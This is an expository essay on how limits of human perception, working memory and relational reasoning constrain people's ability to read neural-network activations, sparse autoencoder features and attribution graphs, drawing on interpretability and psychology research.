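# Human perception and cognition as a limit on reading the internals of AI models

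## What is there to read inside a model?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its weights. A training process adjusts the weights until the outputs come out right, and nobody writes down the rules that result. Interpretability is the field that tries to recover those rules by looking at what the network computes as it runs. Researchers can record every intermediate number exactly and as often as they like, which neuroscientists can't do with a brain. But nobody can take in all those numbers, so people look at a picture, list, diagram or sentence that stands in for them and leaves most of them out. The size of the gap between what researchers can record and what they can take in, and whether better displays, practice or summaries can narrow it, matter for AI safety because one common hope is that people will oversee AI systems by checking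 their internals as well as their behaviour.

### Activations, layer by layer

Language models, the networks behind chatbots, process text as tokens, which are often parts of words. For each token, the model looks up a list of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers. An activation is the list as it stands at one layer for one piece of input.

Each layer takes its input from a running total, called the residual stream, and adds its output back in. The stream has the same width at every layer, which, as *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) points out, makes layers easier to compare. A layer does two main kinds of computation, which Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) distinguish in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*: the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes information at one token's position, and attention moves information between positions.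 So the activation for the word "bank" begins as little more than the word's identity, and some layers later it may also encode that the sentence mentioned a river.

At its output, the model has one fixed direction for each token in its vocabulary. It multiplies the final activation by each direction, number by number, and adds up the products to get a total for each token. The token with the highest total is the model's prediction of the next token.

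### How many numbers?

For scale, take the 70-billion-parameter model in Meta's Llama 3 family. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists it with 80 layers and activations of 8,192 numbers. Counting one activation per layer gives

80 × 8,192 = 655,360 numbers per token,

and at 16 bits each that makes 10,485,760 bits, or about 10.5 million. A Llama 3 token covers 3.94 characters of English on average, so a page of 2,000 characters comes to roughly 500 tokens and more than 5 billion bits. The largest model in the family, with 126 layers and activations of 16,384 numbers, produces about 33 million bits per token. Human throughput, the information a person takes in and can act on in a second, is smaller by many orders of magnitude.

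But 10.5 million bits is only a loose upper bound on the information in the lists. Because the computation is deterministic, anyone with the weights and the text so far could regenerate all 655,360 numbers from the identity of the next token, which takes about 17 bits to specify in a vocabulary of a hundred thousand. This is little help to a human reader, who can't run a 70-billion-parameter model in their head. A simpler description that keeps most of the variation in the activations would help. Whether one exists depends on the activations' effective dimension, which is roughly how many independent numbers it takes to specify one activation among all those that actually occur.

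Estimates of how many dimensions a model's activations occupy differ widely. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) measured intrinsic dimension, the smallest number of coordinates that can locate a point on the (possibly curved) surface where the data lie. In six small models with activations of 768 to 2,048 numbers, it peaked at about 19 to 22, or 1–3% of that count. But Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, collected 10 million activations from Llama-3.1-8B and found that the residual stream's effective rank was around 90% of its full width. When they rebuilt the stream from its strongest directions, they needed 96.9% of them to recover 99% of the model's predictive performance.

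Both results can be right. A thread wound through a room is one-dimensional, since one number gives your position along it, but it extends through all three dimensions of the room. To find a point in the room from that number, you also need a map of the thread. Even measures that ignore curvature disagree, because they treat weak directions differently. Suppose data vary strongly along 10 directions and a tenth as much along 1,000 others. The participation ratio, a popular measure that squares the sum of the variances and divides by the sum of their squares, gives an effective dimension of about 40. The effective rank that Wang and colleagues used gives about 890.

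Small samples lower the estimates further. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) show in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* that, under some simplifying assumptions, the reciprocal of the usual participation-ratio estimate is about 1/P + 1/Q + 1/D, where P is the number of inputs, Q the number of units recorded and D the true dimension. With 100 prompts, 8,192 units and a true dimension of 200, the estimate would be about 66.

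The weak directions also affect a model's output. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, examined eighteen models of 7 to 120 billion parameters and found a narrow region close to the direction of the predicted token. On prompts that call for a one-token answer, the region had fewer than 20 effective dimensions, and this number did not grow with model width. (These figures come from structured prompt sets, so the caution about samples applies.) The thousands of remaining directions varied little from prompt to prompt and aligned only weakly with the next token, but disturbing them still made the output worse. A description that kept only the high-variance part would therefore look accurate while omitting directions the output depends on.

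The true amount is lower than 10.5 million bits, but there is no agreed figure for it. How much lower depends on what information the reader is willing to lose.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

A neuron is a single unit in a layer, and it produces one number. Going through the neurons one at a time to find out what each stands for doesn't work, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. In an older image classifier, one neuron responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

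The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. Two dimensions have room for only two directions at right angles to each other, but thousands of dimensions have room for an enormous number that are almost at right angles. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the effect by training tiny networks to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then recover them. The network kept only the two most important features when all five were present most of the time, but stored more than two, in overlapping directions, when each was usually absent.

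This overlap is worthwhile because features are rare. One feature's presence looks like a faint presence of its neighbours, but this interference seldom does harm if features seldom occur together. A step in the network that sets negative values to zero can remove much of the remaining interference. Because of the overlap, a single neuron responds slightly to every feature whose direction partly aligns with it, so the list of things that trigger it looks like a jumble.

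Elhage and colleagues said they did not know how far their toy results carry over to real networks, and superposition in large models is still a hypothesis, though a widely held one. Neurons can also become mixed-up without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give an example with one on/off neuron and four equally likely situations, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only in the first situation, the model predicts that token correctly and otherwise splits its probability equally among the other three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires in the first two situations, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.7. Training for accurate prediction therefore favours the mixed-up neuron, although nothing is in superposition.

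### Features, sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs

If neurons are the wrong unit, directions in activation space may be a better one. A feature is a direction that stands for something, such as a topic or an image pattern, though Elhage and colleagues admit that they have no fully satisfactory definition. The classic example comes from word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a list close to the one for "queen", as though one direction stood for gender.

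A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that looks for such directions automatically. It rewrites an activation x as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …,

where b is a fixed offset, each d is the direction of one feature from a large dictionary, and each f is how strongly that feature is present. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises the total strength, which forces most of the f's to zero for any given token. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, did this for the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model made by Anthropic, with dictionaries of up to 34 million features. On average fewer than 300 were active on a token, and the rebuilt activations explained at least 65% of the variance. Picking one feature out of 34 million takes 25 bits, so a list of 300 runs to about 7,500 bits before the strengths, against 131,072 for one raw activation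 of the Llama size above. That is a big saving. It still covers a single layer, and up to a third of the variation is missing.

An SAE shows which features are present but not what they do. An attribution graph shows some of this by mapping which features influenced other features and the output on one prompt. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) draw these graphs by replacing a model's MLPs with a stand-in built from features and calculating how much each active feature adds to later ones. They gave a model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" feed features that promote each word's first letter, and these feed a feature that promotes "DAG".

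That tidy story is a simplification of the full graph, which can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and loses 20% of the behaviour explained. What is left often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, which Ameisen and colleagues call "too much information to interpret all at once". The original method also took the movement of information between tokens as given, and Kamath and colleagues set out to explain it. Researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode have since replicated and extended the work, according to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model internals. But trained researchers still have to interpret the outputs of both tools, as Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges. That paper introduces a method that describes activations in words instead.

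### The problem in 2018

The complaint that there is too much to look at is older than any of these tools. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) presented interactive displays for GoogLeNet, an image classifier. GoogLeNet runs the same detectors at every position in an image, so the paper pictured each layer's output as a cube, with two axes for position and one for the type of detector. Users could view slices of the cube by position or by detector, but either way they lost information. For example, learning that a floppy-ear detector contributed to the label "Labrador retriever" is more interesting if you also know where in the image it fired. Showing every neuron would have kept all the information, but users would have faced tens of thousands of items. Even the hundreds of detectors could overwhelm a user, and checking the many that had only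 a slight effect would have taken hours.

In a section called "Making Things Human-Scale", "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" proposes using an algorithm to find neurons that fire together and showing each set as one item. This reduces a layer to a handful of groups, but the groups apply to only one image. The paper acknowledges that any grouping loses information, so a designer must choose what to preserve, such as what the network detected or what caused its answer. It also cautions that verbal labels lose information. GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors, tuned to different degrees of droop, and the label "floppy ear" hides the difference.

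SAEs have since replaced the per-image groups with dictionaries that stay fixed across inputs. The trade-off remains, and Sarkar (2022) argues in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* that it gets worse with scale, because people can take in only so much information and explanations of larger models must therefore compress more. The largest Llama 3 model has nearly sixteen times as many activation numbers per token as the smallest, so an explanation of fixed length would have to compress them nearly sixteen times as much. If effective dimension grows more slowly than width, as the measurements on six small models suggest, the required compression still increases with scale, but by less than the raw count implies.

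### Four things "reading" can mean

Whether people can read a model depends on what "reading" means. The word refers to at least four abilities, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

Noticing means detecting that something is there, such as an activation unlike the others or an unexplained part of a computation, without necessarily knowing what it is. Error nodes in attribution graphs are a pure example, because they mark where the features failed to reconstruct what the model computed and have no labels.

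Researchers name a feature by attaching a description to it, usually after looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. Templeton and colleagues' best-known example is a feature they named for the Golden Gate Bridge, because essentially all the inputs that activated it most strongly referred to the bridge.

It is harder to predict whether the feature will be active on an input nobody has looked at yet. Templeton and colleagues report that the bridge feature is also active, more weakly, on other bridges, tourist attractions and monuments. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of notes on their work, argues that most of the time the feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the Golden Gate Bridge, and that the name gives a false sense of security. If so, a person could name the feature correctly from its top examples and still fail to predict most of its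 activations.

Tracing means following how something inside the model affects the output. Bricken and colleagues list this separately from knowing when a feature is active, and Templeton and colleagues test the two separately. The difference matters most for features that sound alarming. A model may have a feature for deception because it has to process stories about liars, and Templeton and colleagues warn against reading much into the mere existence of such features.

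Researchers usually have to interfere with a model to trace an effect. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) played the sound of rain to a network that classifies sounds, but replaced the output of one early module with its output for a vacuum cleaner. The score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and the network changed its answer. The test shows that the module affects the answer, and a researcher could run it without naming anything in the module's output.

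## How much can a person take in and hold in mind at once?

All four kinds of reading end with a person, who can take in information only so fast and keep only so much in mind. Psychologists have measured both limits, but they used tones, playing cards and bar charts instead of activations, so their numbers apply only roughly to interpretability.

### About ten bits per second

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) reviewed measurements from most of a century and estimated human throughput at about 10 bits per second.

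Their first example is a typist copying a manuscript. An advanced typist manages 120 words a minute, which gives

2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second.

The last factor is surprisingly small because English is so predictable that someone who knows the text so far can often guess the next letter. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1951 that a character carries only about 1 bit, compared with the 5 bits each keystroke would carry if the typist were choosing among 32 equally likely keys. Typists depend on this predictability, and they slow down sharply when copying random characters. Also, 120 words a minute is fast. The 168,000 volunteers in the typing study behind that figure averaged 51, according to The New York Times (2024), which works out at about 4 bits per second.

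To test whether typists are limited only by their fingers, Zheng and Meister looked for tasks in which people take in the information first and act on it afterwards. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor inspects a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. Tommy Cherry, who set a record of 12.78 seconds in 2023, spent about 5.5 seconds on inspection. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so identifying one takes 65 bits, which over 5.5 seconds is 11.8 bits per second. Competitors tend to split their time about equally between looking and turning, though you would expect them to spend most of it turning if their hands were the bottleneck.

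Memory contests give similar figures. One record holder studied pages of binary digits for five minutes and recalled 1,467 of them, a rate of 4.9 bits per second. Another memorised the order of a shuffled deck of cards in 12.74 seconds, and had to wait until five minutes after first seeing the deck to begin recalling it. A deck has about 2²²⁶ possible orders, so the rate was 17.7 bits per second. In laboratory experiments where people press the key that matches a flashing lamp, reaction time grows with the logarithm of the number of lamps, and the rate is about 5 bits per second.

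The senses are much faster. Zheng and Meister estimate that a single cone, the type of cell in the eye that handles daylight vision, can transmit about 270 bits per second. The 6 million cones in an eye can therefore transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, roughly a hundred million times human throughput. The retina compresses this signal before sending it down the optic nerve, whose capacity Zheng and Meister put at 100 million bits per second or less. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites a lower estimate of about 10 million, which other researchers obtained by scaling up recordings from guinea pigs.

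On either estimate, the optic nerve could carry all 10.5 million bits of one Llama 3 token in about a second. Since the eye isn't the bottleneck, a bigger or sharper screen won't remove the limit. Nobody knows what causes it. Psychologists have often attributed it to some limited resource in the brain that mental tasks compete for, but Zheng and Meister found no convincing proposal for what that resource might be.

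### Is the figure too low?

The same review lists higher estimates of 39 bits per second for speech, averaged over 17 languages, and 28 to 45 for reading. Zheng and Meister argue that the true rate for speech is lower, because the estimate ignores much of the redundancy in language, and that 39 is still of the same order of magnitude as their own figure. The size of the correction depends on whether the rate is calculated from speech sounds or from words. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison* (2025), a paper on human speech and animal calls, quotes 39 bits per second for speech sounds but only about 13 for words.

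The highest estimate, 30 to 50 bits per second, comes from a 1956 experiment in which people saw 16 line drawings for half a second and most people recognised two. Naming two objects out of a repertoire of a thousand takes 20 bits, which over half a second is 40 bits per second. This rate counts only the time the drawings were on the screen, not the time people needed to name them, so it describes a short burst. The lowest estimate, 3 to 4 bits per second, is for the capacity to select and prioritise information. It comes from *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (Wu, Dufford and colleagues, 2016), which varied how uncertain a stimulus was and how long people saw it. Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking* gives the range across studies as about 5 to 20 bits per second. A range of 3 to 50 would cover nearly all the estimates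 above, and its width makes no difference to a comparison with millions.

Another objection is about what counts as information. A typist also strikes each key with a particular force and for a particular number of milliseconds, and if you measured these finely enough you could get any rate you liked. Zheng and Meister's answer is that the task settles what counts. Pressing a different key changes the text and holding the key down for 92 milliseconds instead of 91 doesn't. Formally, they define the information as

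I = H(A) − H(A|C),

where H(A) is the uncertainty about what the person will do next, and H(A|C) is the uncertainty that remains once you know the context, meaning the task and everything the person has done so far. For error-free copying the second term is zero, because the manuscript determines every keystroke.

This definition leaves out much of what bodies and brains do. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out that a skilled cuber makes only a few decisions a second, such as which face to turn, but each turn also involves grip, muscle coordination and correction by touch, none of which counts toward the total. Jiang also considers it an open question whether people have a faster internal stream of plans or meanings that never shows up in their behaviour.

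Under this definition, a researcher who looks at a screen full of activations and correctly answers "yes, something is wrong here" has delivered at most one bit, however much data the answer depended on. Zheng and Meister make a similar point about AlexNet, an image classifier that extracts about 10 bits (one category out of a thousand) from an image of 1.2 million bits. Human vision does something comparable when you recognise a face. Low throughput therefore limits how many distinctions a person can draw per second, but not how much data each one can depend on. A display of activations could in principle use the eye's enormous parallel capacity to sift the data, provided that human vision picks up the patterns that matter.

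The best-supported objection concerns unconscious processing. Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski, whose published comment Xie and Alanwar describe, argue that the limit applies to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement, which on their account carries most of a person's information. Standing, walking and recovering from a trip would all add to the total. Matt Angle of Paradromics, a brain-implant company with a commercial interest in high data rates, gives a rough idea of how much in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. Tracking 14 groups of joints, with 10 possible positions each, 10 times a second takes about 465 bits per second. (That is an upper bound on what those positions convey, since joints don't move independently of each other.)

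Zheng and Meister do discuss unconscious perception. They consider kittens raised among vertical stripes, whose brains adapted to a world where lines ran within about 20 degrees of vertical on either side. Narrowing the possible orientations from 180 degrees to 40 takes log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits, so even a perfect adaptation would have absorbed very little information. This example addresses unconscious vision but not Sauerbrei's point about movement. That gap may not matter much here, because someone who oversees a model has to reach a conclusion and report it, which is a conscious task. For conscious tasks, Sauerbrei told The New York Times that the argument for a low rate is "pretty airtight".

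Sharp, detailed vision covers only a few degrees around the point you are looking at. The rest seems sharp because it becomes so whenever you look there, so people tend to feel that they see too much at a glance for the figure to be right. Zheng and Meister call this impression an illusion. They also doubt claims of photographic memory. In 1970 researchers reported one person who could memorise a pattern of 10,000 random dots well enough to fuse it with a second pattern seen on another day, which would require nearly 100 bits per second, but no supporting reports have appeared since.

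### Twelve days for one token

At 10 bits per second, a person would need about 12 days without sleep to take in the 10,485,760 bits of one Llama 3 token. At 50 bits per second, it would take more than two days. A page of 500 tokens would take between 16 and 17 years at 10 bits per second.

This calculation illustrates the scale of the problem but isn't an estimate of how long anything would take. The 10.5 million bits are only an upper bound, and the 10 bits per second come from people with a lot of practice at handling familiar things like English words and playing cards. Typists slow down when the text is random, and a list of activations looks random to everyone, so the real rate would probably be lower. Researchers also only want to answer some question about an activation, not memorise it, and the answer may be only a few bits long.

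Compression greatly shortens the reading time. At 10 bits per second, a person would need twelve and a half minutes to read the 7,500-bit list of features that a sparse autoencoder gives for one activation. That is no longer absurd, though it is still slow for one layer and one token.

A thousand people working in parallel could read one token's activations in under 18 minutes, but each of them would know only about a thousandth of the numbers, and nobody would know how the parts fit together. To work that out, someone has to hold several parts in mind at once. The number of things a person can hold in mind is a separate limit from how fast they can take them in.

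### How many things fit in mind?

George Miller's classic paper *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956) is famous for its discussion of memory but begins with experiments on judgment. In some of these, people heard one tone at a time and had to say which of a known set it was. They made no mistakes with two or three tones but often confused them with five or more. As the set grew, the information their answers conveyed levelled off at about 2.5 bits, equivalent to telling about six pitches apart without error. The equivalent number of levels was about five for loudness, about four for saltiness, and about ten for the position of a pointer on a line. The average across the single dimensions Miller reviewed was 2.6 bits, or between six and seven categories.

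Some displays show the strength of a feature as a shade of colour. An activation stored at 16 bits can take up to 65,536 values, but a reader looking at one patch can reliably identify perhaps six. Readers can distinguish much closer shades when two patches are side by side, because comparing is easier than identifying. Varying several dimensions at once also lets a reader take in more information, though less than the sum of what each dimension would give alone.

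Miller also studied how many items people can repeat back after hearing them once, which is around seven. People can repeat about nine binary digits (9 bits) or about five words from a list of a thousand (about 50 bits), so the limit isn't a fixed number of bits. Miller concluded that immediate memory holds a roughly fixed number of chunks, where a chunk is a group of items that a person has learned to treat as one. For example, someone who knows of the FBI can hold the letters F, B and I as one chunk instead of three. Experts have far more chunks for their subject than beginners do, and larger ones, which is one reason why practice might help people read models.

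Nelson Cowan argued in *The Magical Number 4 in Short-Term Memory* (2001) that seven is too high an estimate of how many chunks people can hold in mind. People silently rehearse a list and group its items as they hear it, so the seven items they remember may form fewer than seven chunks. Cowan collected experiments that made rehearsal and grouping difficult, for example by showing many items very briefly or by having people repeat an irrelevant word. In those experiments, the limit was about four chunks, with a normal range of three to five.

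Researchers disagree about whether working memory really has four slots. Alvarez and Cavanagh, in *The Capacity of Visual Short-Term Memory* (2004), found that people could remember about 4.4 coloured squares but only 1.6 shaded cubes, so the number depends on how complicated the items are. Bays and Husain, in *Dynamic Shifts of Limited Working Memory Resources in Human Vision* (2008), tested how precisely people remembered the position and orientation of items. Precision fell when a second item was added and kept falling as the number grew, with no sudden failure after the fourth. Attending to an item made people's memory of it more precise and their memory of the others less precise. This suggests that working memory is a limited resource that people can divide unevenly among items. *Clear Evidence for Item Limits in Visual Working Memory* (2017), by Adam, Vogel and Awh, supports a fixed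 limit instead. When people had to report all six items of a display, many participants' answers for the last few looked like pure guesses.

The two theories have nearly the same consequence for someone reading a model, who will either remember about four things and lose the rest or remember more things but each one only vaguely. The limit is tighter if you have to remember which property belongs to which part while the parts move. Xu and Franconeri, in *Capacity for Visual Features in Mental Rotation* (2015), asked people to mentally rotate a simple shape with differently coloured parts, and found that they could remember the correct part for only one colour.

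A list of 300 active features is far longer than the four items a person can hold in mind at once, but readers can look back at it on the screen as often as they like. They need to keep in mind only the features they are comparing or combining at that moment. The length of the list therefore matters less than how much of it they must combine to answer a question.

### How many variables can a person relate?

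Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998), in *Processing Capacity Defined by Relational Complexity*, distinguish between storing information and processing it. When you add 79 and 86 in your head, you may store a partial result for later. Working out 9 + 6 is processing, because the answer depends on both numbers. They propose measuring the difficulty of processing by relational complexity, the number of variables a person has to relate in a single step.

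Halford, Wilson and Phillips concluded from earlier studies that adults can process about one relation among four variables at a time, which they call a soft limit. Their example is choosing a restaurant. If the choice depends only on how much money you have, there are two variables, money and restaurant. If you spend more on important occasions, but only when you have plenty of money, the importance of the occasion is a third variable. If hunger also makes you extravagant, except when you are really poor, hunger is a fourth. A task is as complex as its hardest step, so counting the peas in a box has many steps but low complexity.

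The limit is hard to test directly because people split hard problems into easier ones without thinking about it. Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005), in *How many variables can humans process?*, therefore used statistical interactions, where the effect of one variable depends on the values of the others. Suppose a feature in a language model makes a certain word more likely. In a two-way interaction, the size of this effect depends on whether a second feature is active. In a three-way interaction, the difference the second feature makes depends on a third, and so on. People can't work through the variables one at a time, because no variable has an effect that can be worked out without the others.

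The participants were 30 academics who were used to interpreting this kind of data. According to *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a press release on the study, each problem consisted of a set of graphs and an incomplete verbal description of an interaction between fictitious variables. Participants had to complete the description to match the graphs. The interactions involved two to five variables. The researchers timed each answer and then asked participants how confident they were in it.

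Participants were significantly slower, less accurate and less confident on four-way interactions than on three-way ones. On five-way interactions they did no better than chance. Some said they kept losing information, and another said of the four-way problems, "Everything fell apart and I had to go back" (University of Queensland, *How much information is too much information?*, 2005). Halford, Baker and colleagues concluded that four variables are at the limit of human processing capacity.

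This was a small study with one kind of problem. If each variable has two values, a five-way interaction needs 32 bars, against 8 for a three-way one, so some of the difficulty may have come from finding the right bars rather than thinking about them. The two papers also counted variables differently. The 1998 paper included the outcome, which would make a four-way interaction a relation among five variables. Neither problem would move the limit very far, and even people who read such graphs for a living could not interpret five-way interactions. Halford also warned that overloaded workers may simplify the task by ignoring some of the variables. That would be worse than giving up, because they could reach a wrong decision without realising they had left anything out.

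People often handle more than four variables, as engineers do when they design aircraft, by chunking and by working in steps. Several commentators on the 1998 paper thought that this undermined the theory. One of them, Juan Pascual-Leone, called the two strategies loopholes, because the theory could always explain away a success on a complex task by saying that the person had simplified it. In *Relational Complexity Metric Is Effective When Assessments Are Based on Actual Cognitive Processes*, Halford and his co-authors answer that people simplify tasks whenever they can, but that they can't always do so, because variables that interact have to be judged together. The bar-graph experiment weakens the objection because it tested the limit on problems that are hard to split.

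Both strategies also have drawbacks. Chunking turns several variables into one and hides the relations among them. You can treat speed as a single quantity, but to work out how it changes when the distance doubles and the time stays the same, you have to split it into distance and time again. Researchers who combine several features into one labelled node of an attribution graph likewise get a simpler graph but can no longer see how those features differ.

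Working in steps requires a plan, and making the plan may require holding the whole structure in mind at once. The authors' reply gives this puzzle: five days after the day before yesterday is Friday, so what day is tomorrow? If the days are numbered from Sunday as 1 and tomorrow is x, the puzzle becomes x + 5 − 2 − 1 = 6, which is easy to solve and gives x = 4, or Wednesday. Most people find the puzzle much harder than the equation because they have to work out which equation to write down.

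Attribution graphs partly address the limit on how much a person can hold in mind, because a reader can follow the contributions from feature to feature one at a time. If the contributions simply add up, the reader never has to relate more than two or three things at once. The limit matters again when the question is about an interaction, such as whether removing two features together would change the answer even though removing either one alone has little effect.

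### Three limits and four kinds of reading

The limits on bits per second, items held in mind and variables related at once are separate, and a person can reach one while staying well within another. The champion who memorised a deck of cards took in 226 bits and kept 52 cards in order, which doesn't contradict Cowan's limit on items held in mind. Memory athletes typically imagine placing the items along a route through a familiar place, so most of the deck is in long-term memory and only a few cards are in mind at a time. In the bar-graph experiment, 32 bars at 3 bits each came to 96 bits, which a person can take in within ten seconds at the usual rate, but the participants still couldn't say how five variables interacted.

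These limits also have different remedies. Extra time makes up for taking in information slowly, and notes or a screen make up for a small working memory. Neither helps much with five interacting variables until someone finds a way to break the problem into smaller parts.

The main limit on what people notice is how quickly they can look at things. Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary had 34 million features, and looking at each for one second would take 393 days without a break. This limit doesn't apply when something stands out from its surroundings, because vision then searches the whole display in parallel. People can also pick up some averages from a brief look. How far they can rely on these abilities when looking at activations depends on the display.

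Feature names are short, so the rate at which a person can process information hardly matters when researchers are looking for one. The inputs that activate the feature most strongly can stay on the screen, but researchers have to keep the possible names, and the examples that count against each, in their heads or in notes. The limit that matters is therefore how many items they can hold in mind at once, and a researcher who reaches it may well settle for the first name that fits the top few examples.

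Predicting a feature's response can run into either of the other two limits, depending on the feature. If the feature responds to bridges, monuments and tourist attractions separately, the reader has to remember a list. If it responds to bridges only in travel writing, and to monuments only when the text mentions a photograph, the reader has to relate the conditions to each other. With a few more such conditions, the task starts to resemble interpreting Halford's bar graphs.

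Tracing is mostly limited by the number of variables a person can relate at once, although going through a graph with tens of thousands of edges also takes hours at one second per edge. Experiments partly reduce this difficulty. When Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro swapped the output of one module in their sound classifier, they only had to compare the network's scores before and after. But ten features can be switched off in 1,023 combinations, so a researcher needs either some idea of how the features interact, to choose which combinations to test, or a machine that tries them all.

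## What can people see correctly in pictures of high-dimensional data?

People can make only a few decisions a second, but each can use information from a whole picture. A red circle among blue ones stands out almost at once, however many blue ones there are. *Studying the Separability of Visual Channel Pairs in Symbol Maps* (Talkad Sukumar, Porfiri and Nov, 2026) reports that people typically detect such basic differences within 200 to 250 milliseconds. Activations are numbers with no colours or positions of their own, so someone has to decide how to draw them, and that decision affects what people see.

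### Values, averages and correlations

Cleveland and McGill (1984), in *Graphical Perception*, asked people to estimate the length of one marked bar as a percentage of another's. When both bars stood on the same baseline, people could compare the positions of their tops. When the bars were segments stacked at different heights, people had to compare lengths, and their average errors were 1.4 to 2.5 times as large. In another experiment, errors on pie charts, where people mainly judge angles, were about twice as large as on bar charts.

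Cleveland and McGill ranked position as the most accurate way to show a number, followed by length and angle, then area, then volume, with shading and colour saturation last. Their two experiments did not test area or colour, and they ranked those partly from earlier research. Perceived size tends to grow as a power of true size, and for area the power is usually below 1. If it is 0.7, a circle with twice the area looks only about 1.6 times as big. *An experiment in graphical perception* describes a later experiment that did test area, which came last of six kinds of judgment.

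Jeffrey Heer and Michael Bostock repeated the original experiments with online workers, and *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* (2026) reports that the ranking largely held. But *Revisiting Channel Effectiveness* (2026) cites several studies in which the ranking changed with the task and the data. In *The Risks of Ranking* (2022), Davis, Pu and colleagues also found differences between individuals.

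The ranking also failed in a test of memory. McColeman, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Ranks of Visual Channels*, showed students a chart for three quarters of a second and then asked them to redraw it. The number of values in the chart affected performance roughly ten times as much as the way the chart showed them. With every type of chart, people did worse on eight values than on four, as you would expect from the limits of working memory. This suggests that a better choice of chart won't help much when people have to remember many values, but it doesn't overturn the 1984 ranking for charts that people can keep looking at.

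People can often judge the average of a group without reading its members one by one, an ability called ensemble perception. Colour works much better for such judgements than its place at the bottom of the ranking suggests. In one study that McColeman and colleagues cite, people judged averages and spread best from colour, although position was better for finding the highest and lowest values. *The Weighted Average Illusion* (2021) reports that ensemble perception can also be biased. When the points in a scatterplot vary in size or lightness, people estimate their average position as though some points counted more than others.

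You could draw an activation of 8,192 numbers as a grid of 64 by 128 coloured squares, and people could probably tell which region was brighter on average. But the order of the numbers in an activation is arbitrary, so a region of the grid has no particular meaning. Such ensemble perception would help only if someone had first worked out which numbers belong together and put them side by side.

People are also quick at judging correlation, the degree to which two quantities rise and fall together. Rensink and Baldridge (2010), in *The Perception of Correlation in Scatterplots*, showed 20 people pairs of scatterplots with 100 points each and asked which plot was more correlated. Answers took 1.6 seconds on average. The smallest difference that people could detect 75% of the time closely followed the formula

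difference = 0.24 × (1/0.907 − r),

where r is the average correlation of the two plots. That gives about 0.26 when r is near 0 and 0.05 when it is near 0.9, so people are about five times as sensitive to differences between strong correlations as between weak ones.

People also underestimate moderate correlations. When asked to adjust a scatterplot so that its correlation was halfway between none and perfect, they chose about 0.74 instead of 0.5. Earlier studies found that people see essentially no correlation below 0.2. People could therefore miss a weak but real relationship between two dimensions of an activation in a scatterplot, although a computer would detect it easily given enough points.

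### How many dimensions can one dot show?

A dot in a scatterplot shows two dimensions by its position. Its colour, size and shape could show three more, but people can't read them all independently. Psychologists call two properties separable if people can attend to either one without interference from the other, and integral if the two blend together. The width and height of a rectangle are integral, because people tend to see its overall shape or area rather than the two lengths.

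Talkad Sukumar and colleagues tested four pairs of visual properties on a map of 11 western US states. Each state had a symbol that varied in two properties, with three levels of each, and participants had to click on the state with the highest value of one property while ignoring the other. Colour and shape interfered with each other least, and size and orientation most. Participants also did better when they had to read colour or shape than when they had to read size.

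These results cover only pairs of visual properties. Talkad Sukumar and colleagues cite warnings that interference can compound as designers add more properties, even ones that seem separable two at a time. Memory limits make this worse, since McColeman and colleagues note that people find it extremely hard to remember combinations such as colour and orientation for more than one or two objects. So a single dot can show perhaps five of an activation's 8,192 dimensions, and it shows some of those badly.

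### Many small plots

A designer can draw many simple plots instead of putting everything into one dot. A scatterplot matrix, a grid with one small scatterplot for each pair of dimensions, suits people's skill at judging correlation. In *Beyond Weber's Law*, Kay and Heer (2016) reanalysed data on how well people judge correlation in different charts. They found that only scatterplots combined high precision for both positive and negative correlations with little variation between individuals. In another experiment, cited by McColeman and colleagues, scatterplots also had an advantage for spotting anomalies, but not for finding clusters.

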